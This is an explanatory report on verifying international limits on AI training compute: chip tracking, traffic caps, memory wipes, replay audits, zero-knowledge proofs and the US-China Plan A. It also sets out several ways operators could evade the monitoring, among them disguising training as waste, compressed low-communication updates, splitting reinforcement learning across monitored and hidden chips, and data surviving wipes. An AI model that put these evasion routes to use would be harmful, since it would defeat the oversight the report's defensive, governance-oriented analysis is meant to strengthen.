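The parties can tolerate missing chips only if there are too few to build an illegal cluster. Suppose they have declared 20 million chips. An owner would have to divert 0.5 percent of them to build a secret cluster of 100,000, but only 0.0005 percent to build one of 100. Losses also accumulate, so under a ten-year treaty with a limit of 10,000 chips, the inspectorate can lose track of an average of at most 1,000 a year, or 0.005 percent of the declared total.

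Inspectors could test a random sample instead of every chip. The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. It also gives how many broken chips to expect in the same sample, assuming Meta's failure rate and a week for each repair. The last column gives the time ordinary failures would take to disable as many chips as the illegal cluster needs.

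| Missing chips | Share of 20 million | Tests needed | Broken chips in the sample | Time for as many ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 2 | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 20 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 200 | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 590,000 | 2,000 | 15 minutes |
| 16 | 0.00008% | 3.4 million | 11,000 | 2.4 minutes |

In every row, the sample contains about three missing chips on average. If 100,000 chips were missing, roughly five chips in the sample would not answer, and inspectors could investigate them all in a day. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would have to find about three missing chips among about 2,000 broken ones. Sending the 590,000 challenges needed in that case is easy to do remotely, so the hard part is working out why some chips don't answer.

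### Broken chips and false alarms

Published failure rates differ, partly because researchers count different events. Meta's figure implies that about 17 percent of chips fail each year, while Parshall's estimate of one annual repair visit for every 16 chips implies about 6 percent. At these rates, 20 million chips would have between 1.25 million and 3.5 million incidents a year. Even at the lower rate, ordinary faults would affect 100 chips every 42 minutes.

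Most of these chips return to work after a restart or repair. But if chips failed at Meta's rate and owners scrapped one after only 1 in 100 failures, they would still scrap 35,000 a year. If failures were independent, chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 190, so inspectors who checked only whether the total looked normal would miss 100 working chips that an owner had reported as scrap. If the limit were 100,000 chips, an owner diverting that many in one year would have to report almost four times the normal amount of scrap.

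Under a treaty with a low limit, inspectors therefore have to track each broken chip individually. They would record its identity before it left the hall, then either watch its destruction or seal it in a container for the repair shop, which would also need monitoring. Under MIRI's rule, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. This prevents a common ambiguity, because a server can fail due to its power supply while all eight of its chips still work.

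If a manufacturer replaces a faulty chip and the owner keeps both, the number of chips in the hall stays correct while a spare goes missing. The register therefore has to match every replacement with a returned or destroyed chip.

### Objections from chipmakers and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the American bill in March 2026 and called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for confirmation. Given the demonstrations on H100s, the basic check looks feasible,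 but it is much less certain that it can withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

Another objection, made in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, is that location software would give hackers a new way into data centres. The risk is real because software that accepts messages from outside can contain mistakes. A gateway that passed only challenges and signatures would reduce the risk, though it would add some delay. On the related worry about spying, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the check would reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about its models or data, and that operators already collect more detailed information, such as temperature and power use.

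China's concern about remote control is harder to dismiss. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities have questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and that Nvidia objects to "kill switches". Supporters answer that measuring a delay doesn't require the ability to turn a chip off. Yet IAPS wrote in its 2024 proposal that regulators might later use other on-chip mechanisms to lock or slow chips remotely. A company that can install a location check through a firmware update may also be able to install such controls. Letting both governments examine the code and requiring both to approve each update would address this concern better than a promise not to add them.

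Beijing also objects to the three American export bills themselves, as Chow (2026) reported in July 2026 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that other countries may see built-in American oversight as a threat to their sovereignty and buy from suppliers that don't include it. A treaty could make the checks mutual, with Chinese-run landmarks checking chips in Virginia and American-run landmarks checking Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia.

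Even then, both governments might hesitate to reveal exactly where their most important data centres are, because a register of addresses would help anyone planning an attack as well as inspectors. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in remote checks that can reveal only a chip's general location. Under a treaty with a low limit, however, that imprecision is also a weakness, because an owner could move chips across town without being detected.

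## Keeping a declared data centre to permitted work

In the other form of escape, chips stay in their declared hall but do secret work. Counts and location checks can't detect this, so inspectors need evidence of what the chips compute.

A treaty that halted training would probably let most of the world's AI chips run existing models but not train new ones, because people would want to keep using the models they have. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the same basic arithmetic as training, so inspectors can't tell from single operations which of the two a chip is doing. They have to rely on other differences, such as how much data the chips exchange.

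### How much unverified work a limit allows

Scher and Thiergart propose a kind of accounting. The operator shows that permitted work took up most of the chips' time, and that too little time remains for a violation. The remainder is easy to compare with a cluster limit:

**hidden chips = chips in the data centre × unverified share of their time**

If 1 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips is unverified, it could hide a secret project using the equivalent of 1,000 chips full-time. The table applies Parshall's assumptions to a centre with 100,000 H100s.

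| Unverified share | Time per chip per day | Equivalent in chips | Possible training in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 10,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1% | 14 minutes | 1,000 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 0.1% | 86 seconds | 100 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 0.016% | 14 seconds | 16 | 8 × 10^23 |

A cluster limit of 100,000 chips would exempt this centre from monitoring. With a limit of 16 chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 14 seconds of each chip's time per day.

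Such precision is hard to reach even with an honest operator. For example, training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so chips perform more operations than the declared job seems to need. A dishonest operator could pass off secret work as this kind of waste. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical restrictions avoid the problem. If a group of chips can't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run, inspectors don't need to know how efficiently it does its declared work.

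### Limits on data flow between racks

A rack is a cabinet of servers. In the newest data centres, each rack contains 72 chips connected by very fast links. In ordinary training, the racks exchange gradients after every step. In inference, each rack receives requests and returns answers, but sends little data to the other racks.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much data chips would exchange in training and in inference (answering requests) for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group of chips would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes per step, or roughly 100 gigabytes a second. Seventy-two chips used only for inference would need about 1.4 megabytes a second. In a small test on two servers, each with two A100s, traffic averaged 1 gigabyte a second in training and about 10 kilobytes a second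 in inference. In both comparisons, training traffic is roughly 100,000 times inference traffic.

A limit on data flow would use this gap as follows:

1. The operator removes the fast network that connects the racks for training, and keeps the one that carries requests and answers.
2. Inspectors install a device on each remaining link that caps the traffic.
3. The operator loads an approved model into every rack from a store that inspectors have checked.
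4. The racks serve users, and inspectors look into any link whose traffic stays near the cap.

The store is necessary because loading a model at a practical speed would exceed the cap. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to load at 10 MB a second.

One suggested cap for inference under Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, is 10 MB a second per rack. At that rate, an uncompressed update for a trillion-parameter model would take 28 hours to send, compared with seconds on the original network. But low-communication training makes the cap much less effective. If racks compressed their updates as tightly as in the Covenant-72B run and exchanged them every 30 steps, each update would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. Thirty steps might take five minutes to compute, so the cap would slow training about tenfold. A data centre with 100,000 chips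 could still do as much secret training as 10,000 unrestricted ones.

The tenfold figure is a rough extrapolation. Covenant-72B had about 20 participants, while 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. The efficiency losses from so many separate copies of a model could be far larger, but researchers keep improving these methods.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a stricter limit of 1 MB a second between servers. Low-communication training cut the traffic of one run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but sending even that much would take 28 hours at their limit. Traffic from generating text summaries stayed well below the limit. Generating images at one request every two seconds peaked at 0.7 MB a second, so a busier server would need a higher limit.

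The way a service sends text also affects how much data leaves the rack. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that chat services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. If 72 chips each produced 10,000 tokens a second, the packaging alone would total 144 MB a second. Operators would have to add it outside the rack to stay below a cap of 10 MB a second.

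Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser cap of 125 MB a second per rack, along with two other restrictions. A router would send each request to a random rack, so racks couldn't easily pass data to one another. Each rack would also have only enough memory to run today's largest models. Training a model ten times larger would need the memory of 36 to 71 racks. Lucid, a startup that develops verification technology, estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many chips as usual. An AI research tool produced the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody has yet tested the design against an attacker.

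Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's largest. At its cap, sending a 27-gigabyte update would take less than four minutes, so the cap alone would hardly slow a trillion-parameter run. Smaller models might not need the network at all. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips has about as much computing power as 160 H100s and could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months on its own, though reaching 10^27 FLOP would take it nearly 250 years. Limits on data flow therefore suit a high training limit much better than the lower one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

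Inspectors learn only how much data crosses each link, so the method exposes almost no secrets. But they have to trust the device that measures the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype reads counters on the operator's own servers, which a dishonest operator could falsify. Lucid suggests connecting two devices in series, one made by each side, so that the traffic stays within the cap if either device works. The equipment is ordinary and cheap, and most of the burden falls on the model's developers. Under Lucid's design, for example, a model that used to search the web from inside its rack would have to send a request to software outside and wait for the result.

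Reinforcement learning weakens the method further. A model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that a developer could generate the attempts on the 95 percent of its chips that inspectors monitor and do the learning on a hidden 5 percent, and concludes that this would probably make current prototypes ineffective. In that case, data flowing into a rack matters as well as data flowing out, because the monitored chips need regular copies of the improved model.

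### Verified memory wipes

Inspectors could interrupt secret training inside a rack by making the operator erase the rack's memory at regular intervals and then reload an approved model. The operator would lose any progress it had not already sent out. If data could leave the rack at no more than 10 MB a second, a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to save elsewhere, so a daily wipe would destroy much of the work. Smaller models could be saved faster, and the operator could compress a large one to shorten the transfer.

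The difficulty is proving that the erasure took place on machines that the inspectors don't control. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, by a British hardware engineering firm, describes a method called proof of secure erasure:

1. Inspectors send the rack a short random starting number.
2. The rack calculates a huge set of further numbers from it and fills its entire memory with them.
3. Inspectors ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations.
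4. The rack must answer within about a millisecond, which is too short a time to recalculate a number that it has not stored.

If the answers are correct and prompt, the numbers must be in memory, leaving no room for anything else. The whole rack has to go through the procedure at once, since data could otherwise move to another device ahead of the wipe.

The calculation must be slow enough to defeat a cheat but fast enough to be practical. In Amodo Design's tests, the processor could perform about 40,900 steps in a millisecond, so the engineers made each number take at least 65,536 steps to recalculate. Filling 130 gigabytes with such numbers in the simplest way would require over 2,000 times as many intermediate numbers as the memory can store, and would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel was far quicker.

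Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200 rack, a current Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. Both figures are extrapolations. The engineers measured calculation speeds on H200 hardware and scaled them up. For the disks, they filled a one-terabyte drive, which took an hour and a half because it soon slowed from its advertised speed to about 160 MB a second. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes of storage would need more than a day. They also ran the erasure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2,000 MB of working memory as well as an attached drive.

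Estimates of how much data would survive a wipe differ enormously. Amodo Design expects less than about one gigabyte to remain, mainly the basic software that carries out the wipe. But solid-state drives contain spare storage that a server can't normally reach. On one reading of the firm's figures, this comes to more than 100 terabytes per rack, about a fifth of the 500 terabytes it estimates for a whole rack and enough for many copies of a large model. The obvious remedy is to keep disks out of the racks, which would also shorten the wipe to 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up about 3 percent of the rack's working time, whereas a 24-hour wipe every day would leave no time for work.

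Memory wipes reveal nothing about the operator's models or customers, and inspectors need to trust only their own clock and calculations. But a wipe shows only that the rack has kept no data from before the wipe, not what the chips did earlier or will do next.

### Recorded traffic and replay

Replay gives more direct evidence of what a data centre computes. Inspectors record the traffic in and out, repeat a random sample of the computations and check that they get the same results:

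1. Devices called network taps copy all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips.
2. Each tap condenses the data into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data are.
3. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data. It can't substitute other data, because the hash would differ.
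5. A separate computer runs the approved model on the recorded requests and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

A data centre that secretly trained a model would have to send out data that no approved model could have produced from the recorded requests. Replay computers could catch this even if they were few and slow. If they had 1 percent of the centre's capacity and needed ten times as much capacity as the centre for each computation, they could check one computation in a thousand. An operator who falsified 3,000 computations would then have a 95 percent chance of being caught.

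Replay works only if the same calculation always gives the same answer. AI chips often give different answers because they round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Developers can force a fixed order. The American company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces its speed by 5 percent, and DeepSeek reports a minimal loss.

False alarms would still occur. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day. If one honest computation in a million failed to match, they would have several false alarms daily. A cheat could also blame a mismatch on a malfunction, so the parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

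Inspectors also have to decide whose computers to use for the replay. If they use their own, they know exactly which program ran, but their machines handle the operator's model and its customers' conversations. If the operator supplies the computers, its secrets are safe, but inspectors can't be sure what the machines did. Strict limits on outgoing data would protect the model itself, since a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit a second, but not a valuable training method that fits on a page or a single customer's medical history.

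### Cankaya's design without a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to build a processor that both governments would trust, although such a processor would settle the question. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that the change is hardly visible even under an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

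In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors. The audit takes place in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre, where both sides install computers. Both sets of computers repeat the selected computation, and the room releases a verdict only if the two sets agree. By default the verdict contains little more than the hashes the inspectors chose, and confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

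The two sides share only simple optical parts that both can examine. One is a splitter, made of fused glass fibres, that sends identical copies of a signal to both. The operator can see everything that the inspectors' tap sends out, recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap has added nothing else. To prevent hidden signals in the brightness or timing of the light, the operator's equipment receives each message and resends it at a different time. The inspectors also get a copy of the resent signal, so they would notice any change to its content.

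Cankaya and colleagues design a gateway through which all traffic would pass. Some fields in internet messages can take almost any value, so an operator could use them to smuggle data out. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side contributes to the numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.

The gateway aims to prevent the results of secret computation from leaving unnoticed, but it doesn't directly stop the computation. It depends on guards and sensors to make sure that no other connection exists. The design also requires operators to store their traffic or be able to reproduce it. With the packaging described above, storing it would take about 12 terabytes per rack per day in the worst case.

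Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a centre with 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, those limits are $300 million and $30 million, counting only the price of the chips. A demonstration gateway would cost only about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Putting a bound on each computation

Even after a perfect replay, inspectors must still decide whether the program they repeated was inference or training. That is hard because an operator could disguise the code, and future training methods may look unfamiliar. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at the size of the computations. They call a data centre's work compartmentalised if it divides into separate computations, each with a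 small input, a small output and a limited number of operations. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that training a frontier model can't, even with a method designed to pass the test.

A request of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB. A computer with the approved model and its code needs no other input to reproduce the answer. Training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input. A developer might try to split the run into small steps, but each step depends on the model's current state. For a very large model, that state takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times the size of the request.

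The gap is smaller for small models but still wide. By a common rule of 16 bytes per parameter, which Lucid also uses, the training state of a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 160 gigabytes, 80,000 times the size of the request. The method might therefore catch training runs that a cap on traffic would allow. Small adjustments to an existing model involve much less data and would be harder to exclude.

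Because inspectors check only sizes and hashes, the operator could run the replay on its own computers and keep its code secret. The bound also makes random sampling much more effective. Suppose the largest permitted computation processes a million tokens with a model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. If inspectors check one computation in a thousand, an operator could hide about 3,000 computations before the chance of detection reached 95 percent. Those would total 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the draft treaty's training limit. By this calculation, replay could enforce even a very low limit, provided that nothing bypasses the taps and that secret work inside the racks can't build up unseen.

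### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might remove the need for replay computers and audit rooms. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator would first give inspectors a hash of the approved model. Inspectors would then pick a recorded answer at random, and the operator would produce a proof that the approved model gave that answer to the recorded request. Inspectors could check the proof on their own computers without seeing the model's parameters. They would still need taps to show that the record is complete.

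These proofs require a lot of computation. In an informal 2026 experiment with very small models, proving one token took more than a million times as long as generating it. Proving only a random sample of tokens makes this less of an obstacle. A data centre that devoted 0.1 percent of its capacity to proofs could prove one token in every billion. An operator could then falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught, which at a few bytes each would conceal only a few gigabytes of data.

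Public discussion of that calculation produced two corrections. Cryptographers pointed out that a proof for one token normally has to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which multiplies the computation needed by another 10,000 if there are 10,000 earlier tokens on average. The operator could avoid this by also giving inspectors hashes of the intermediate results that a model stores for each token, so that a proof has to cover only one step. But those results take up about 30 kilobytes per token for a large model, much more than the token itself. A billion false steps could therefore conceal tens of terabytes instead of a few gigabytes, enough for dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model. Inspectors would then also need more frequent proofs, proofs that take less computation, or a strict cap on traffic.

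Bugs in proof software are another risk, because they have let people prove false statements undetected. In the same experiment, a simplified, whole-number version of the model made proofs about ten times faster. But its answers sometimes differed slightly from the real model's, which left the operator room to hide about 0.3 bits in each token.

Proofs could also cover permitted training, such as the medium-sized runs that the draft treaty allows with approval. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that a developer commit to a training plan before the run and record hashes of intermediate results throughout it. Proofs would then show that the computation followed the plan, without revealing the model's design. They estimate that this would add less than 10 percent to the cost of training and that a usable demonstration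 is about three years away, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. Their three-year estimate depends on steady progress on all 13 unsolved problems they list.

### Audited reports of how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind Plan A, proposes a less technical system that could start sooner. In Lifland (2026), *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the group calls on AI companies to publish regular reports of how they use their computing power and to let outside auditors check them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

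1. The company logs every job, with the chips, the time, the person responsible and, where relevant, the model and data.
2. It converts the total to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An auditor verifies the report.

The log would also record whether outputs from inference go into training, which is directly relevant to the problem with reinforcement learning. According to Lifland, auditors must confirm that the chips they can see did the reported work and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere.

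Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think auditors using further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose of slowing AI development by moving chips to other work. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses to make AI more capable from 66 to 20 percent, and an error of 6 points could not hide a failure to make that cut.

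The same 6 percent error is far too large for most compute limits. In a 100,000-chip centre it amounts to 6,000 chips, which could reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the estimate for GPT-5, in 740 days. Idle chips alone account for 7 percent in one of Dean and Larsen's example reports, and auditors would have to confirm that they were idle. The system also depends heavily on companies' own records. Legal penalties for false reports, which Dean and Larsen recommend, could deter a company's executives but would do little if their government had ordered the deception.

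### What engineers have built so far

By December 2026, engineers had tested several parts of these systems, but no published trial covered a complete one in a working data centre.

| Method | Built or tested | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow | Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server prototype; a limiter for single server trays by Amodo Design | Lucid Computing's combination of caps and random routing |
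| Memory wipes | erasure of a Raspberry Pi; speed tests on H200 hardware | a proven wipe of a full rack |
| Taps and replay | prototype taps by Amodo Design and another firm, Ulyssean | Cankaya's audit room and full system |
| Bounded computations | none published | Reuter and colleagues' protocols |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | experiments with very small models | proofs for large models, and Peigné and colleagues' system for training |
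| Audited reports | none published | Dean and Larsen's procedure |

More realistic tests have begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot replay system on a rack of H200s. Lucid runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its results, including the failures.

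Replay is far from ready. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, cites Amodo Design's own review of the 17 pieces of engineering that taps and replay require. Work was active on four, had not started on six and was behind schedule on seven. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's proposal, also reports Cankaya's warning that many parts need extensive work. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to install the system within weeks or months of an agreement, so engineers would have to finish most of this work before negotiators knew whether they needed it.

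## Plan A: how much hidden compute a US-China deal could tolerate

The AI Futures Project, which proposed audited reports of chip use, has also designed Plan A, a US-China deal meant to survive some cheating. Declared AI projects would keep growing, so a covert project with a small share of the world's chips should fall far behind them. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

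### The terms of the deal

AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, begins with a US-China agreement in 2029. After a short pause, companies resume building larger models in January 2030. They must publish their research, though not the models they train, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short online summary, adds that development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses. Researchers use this pause to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

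*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the two governments would share the locations of large concentrations of existing chips and have every data centre audited. New chips would come from registered factories that accept inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten, buyers would also register and would need permission to resell. Monitored sites would have to be secure against cyberattack, publish the size of their training runs and prove which code they run, using checks like those in the previous section. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government halt them at any time. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimate that verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

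Plan A also proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's newest data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in Canada. A government that broke the deal openly would then risk losing most of its declared chips. The threat doesn't extend to chips whose location the other side doesn't know.

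Phones and home computers would stay outside the system at first. If their production approached twice the current level, governments would cap it with tradable permits or require designs that can't be used to train AI. At current growth rates, production would approach that level in the mid-2030s, but it could do so sooner in an economy full of robots.

### How much China could hide

A supplement to Plan A estimates how much compute China could gain by diverting chips, starting one year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the operation competently and the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It gives an 80 percent probability that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In July 2026 the median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario has about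 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the median would be 0.75 percent of that stock, or less if the stock had grown by the time the deal began.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that the governments would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the upper end of the supplement's interval, so 98.5 percent looks like a cautious figure rather than a central estimate.

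Keeping hidden compute below even the upper end would require much better accounting than exists today. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5 percent of the world's chips to stay unaccounted for after further tracing, and Epoch AI's median estimate was that chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's compute. The plan's inspections and registers should reduce both figures. But China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022. If it still had a tenth when the deal began, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's compute would mean hiding a seventh of its own.

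The estimate covers only Chinese cheating, but Chinese negotiators would worry about American cheating. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so hiding 2 percent of its own chips would conceal 1.4 percent of the world total. China would therefore need a much more accurate count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones.

Work hidden in declared data centres would add to these totals. One reader quotes the plan's target as 99.99 percent confidence that 99.9 percent of the compute was verified. If inspectors only just met that target on a stock of 200 million chips, the unverified work could equal 200,000 chips running full-time.

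### The chance of finding the project later

The median of 1.5 million is an estimate of what China could acquire, before allowing for later discovery. In the scenario's branch about Chinese cheating, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and sits under a hydroelectric dam. On Parshall's assumptions, 500,000 H100s would draw about 800 MW with cooling. This helps explain the choice of site, because a dam can supply that much electricity without a visible gas plant or an unusual bill.

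In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author says that a project of this size would very likely be detected. The author is less sure of this than of the situation in 2040, when the authors expect lie detectors and better AI verification to make them very confident that no covert project exists.

The search for the covert project could take years and still succeed. A reader inferred from the scenario that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and the author who replied explained the slow pace without disputing the date. If inspectors and spies had a 10 percent chance of finding the project each year, they would have a 77 percent chance of finding it within 14 years. Under a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same rate of discovery would give them less than a 1 percent chance of finding the project before it completed a run of that size, because 500,000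 H100s could finish one in 29 days.

In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more work could greatly improve the model, and asks whether governments could do anything soon to make covert projects much harder. Starting the deal earlier would help, because a covert project that begins with weaker models and algorithms has more progress to make.

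### A fixed limit and a relative limit

The two kinds of limit set different conditions:

**fixed limit: hidden chips ≤ L**

**relative limit: hidden chips ÷ chips of a leading legal project ≤ r**

L does not depend on how many chips the world has. Under a relative limit, the number of hidden chips the parties can tolerate grows with the legal projects.

The world had roughly 20 million chips in March 2026. Hiding 1.5 percent of that stock would mean hiding 300,000 chips, and hiding 0.1 percent would mean hiding 20,000. On Parshall's assumptions, 20,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in two years and 300,000 could do so in seven weeks. The smaller stock would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft after 18 hours, and the larger would pass it after 70 minutes. The table compares both hidden stocks with the fixed cluster limits.

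| Cluster limit, in H100-equivalents | 20,000 hidden chips (0.1%) | 300,000 hidden chips (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | a fifth of the limit | 3 times the limit |
| 10,000 | 2 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 20 times | 300 times |
| 100 | 200 times | 3,000 times |
| 16 | 1,250 times | 18,750 times |

Even the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's interval would therefore break every limit in the table except the highest. Better inspection could not easily meet the lower limits, since the lowest requires inspectors to miss fewer than one chip in a million.

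The same 300,000 chips look less dangerous when compared with the legal projects in Plan A. The scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, which implies growth of about 2.3-fold a year from March 2026, slightly slower than the recent rate. About half of them are used for AI research and development. If ten companies shared that half equally, each would have 10 million and could perform 10^27 FLOP in a day and a half. A covert project with 300,000 would have 3 percent as much computing power as any one of these companies.

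The comparison with legal projects is more reassuring if the parties fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, because other countries would have AI at least as capable as the covert project's. It offers less reassurance to parties who fear that any sufficiently advanced system could escape human control. Scher and colleagues have this second concern, so they count unmonitored chips in absolute numbers.

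### How small the covert project has to be

Even when relative size is what matters, a covert project doesn't need as many chips as the legal projects. The deal deliberately slows the legal projects, while the covert project can go as fast as its hardware allows. The covert project would win if it reached superintelligence before 2040.

Larsen estimates that a developer with a tenth of the research compute would take six times as long to get from automated AI research to superintelligence, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times as long. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The next table extends this estimate to other ratios by assuming that each further tenfold cut has the same effect. The table compares the covert project with one of ten equal companies in 2029.

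| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Company's advantage in compute | Time for a year of the company's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 50-fold | 21 years (8–34) |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 20-fold | 10 years (5–15) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7-fold | 4 years (3–6) |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.6-fold | 3 years (2–3) |

In the scenario, an unrestricted company would be roughly a year from superintelligence when the deal begins, so the second row is broadly consistent with the covert project's 14 years. But a covert project with the median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would finish in the mid-2030s, several years before the legal projects, unless someone discovered it first. By this rough calculation, Plan A can tolerate about 0.25 percent of the world's compute being hidden but not 0.75 percent, so at the median estimate its safety depends on detection.

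The calculation leaves out chip wear, which would slow the covert project, and published research, which would speed it up because the deal's transparency rules would give the cheats nearly every new algorithm. Plan A accepts this drawback. It aims for companies to improve models mainly by adding compute, since a covert project can copy ideas but not data centres.

### The case for stopping altogether

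Plan A also describes an alternative called Plan S, which would indefinitely halt the development of more capable AI. Plan A is sympathetic to Plan S, but predicts that such a halt would attract less support and eventually break down. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers Plan S. He thinks that people who use AI to help with alignment work will probably reach wrong answers and then go ahead anyway. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but sees some chance that attempting it would produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

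One commenter in the online discussion proposes going further and dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and disperse the engineers. The commenter estimates that restarting would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new deal if the first one collapsed. The notes to *Article VII* in the companion version of MIRI's treaty describe the same choice between ensuring that no AI chips exist and monitoring how people use them. That treaty relies on monitoring, which lets countries keep using AI and so gives them a reason to join.

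China's efforts to build its own lithography machines give some evidence of how long rebuilding would take. Another commenter cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025, about six years after the effort began. It had not yet made working chips. The government's target for those was 2028, which would be nine years after the start, even with experienced engineers and an existing supply chain to draw on. But SMIC already makes AI chips without EUV machines, so governments would also have to destroy older equipment that makes chips for phones, cars and much else. Production could restart sooner if they kept more of this equipment.

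### Would 100,000 hidden chips matter more?

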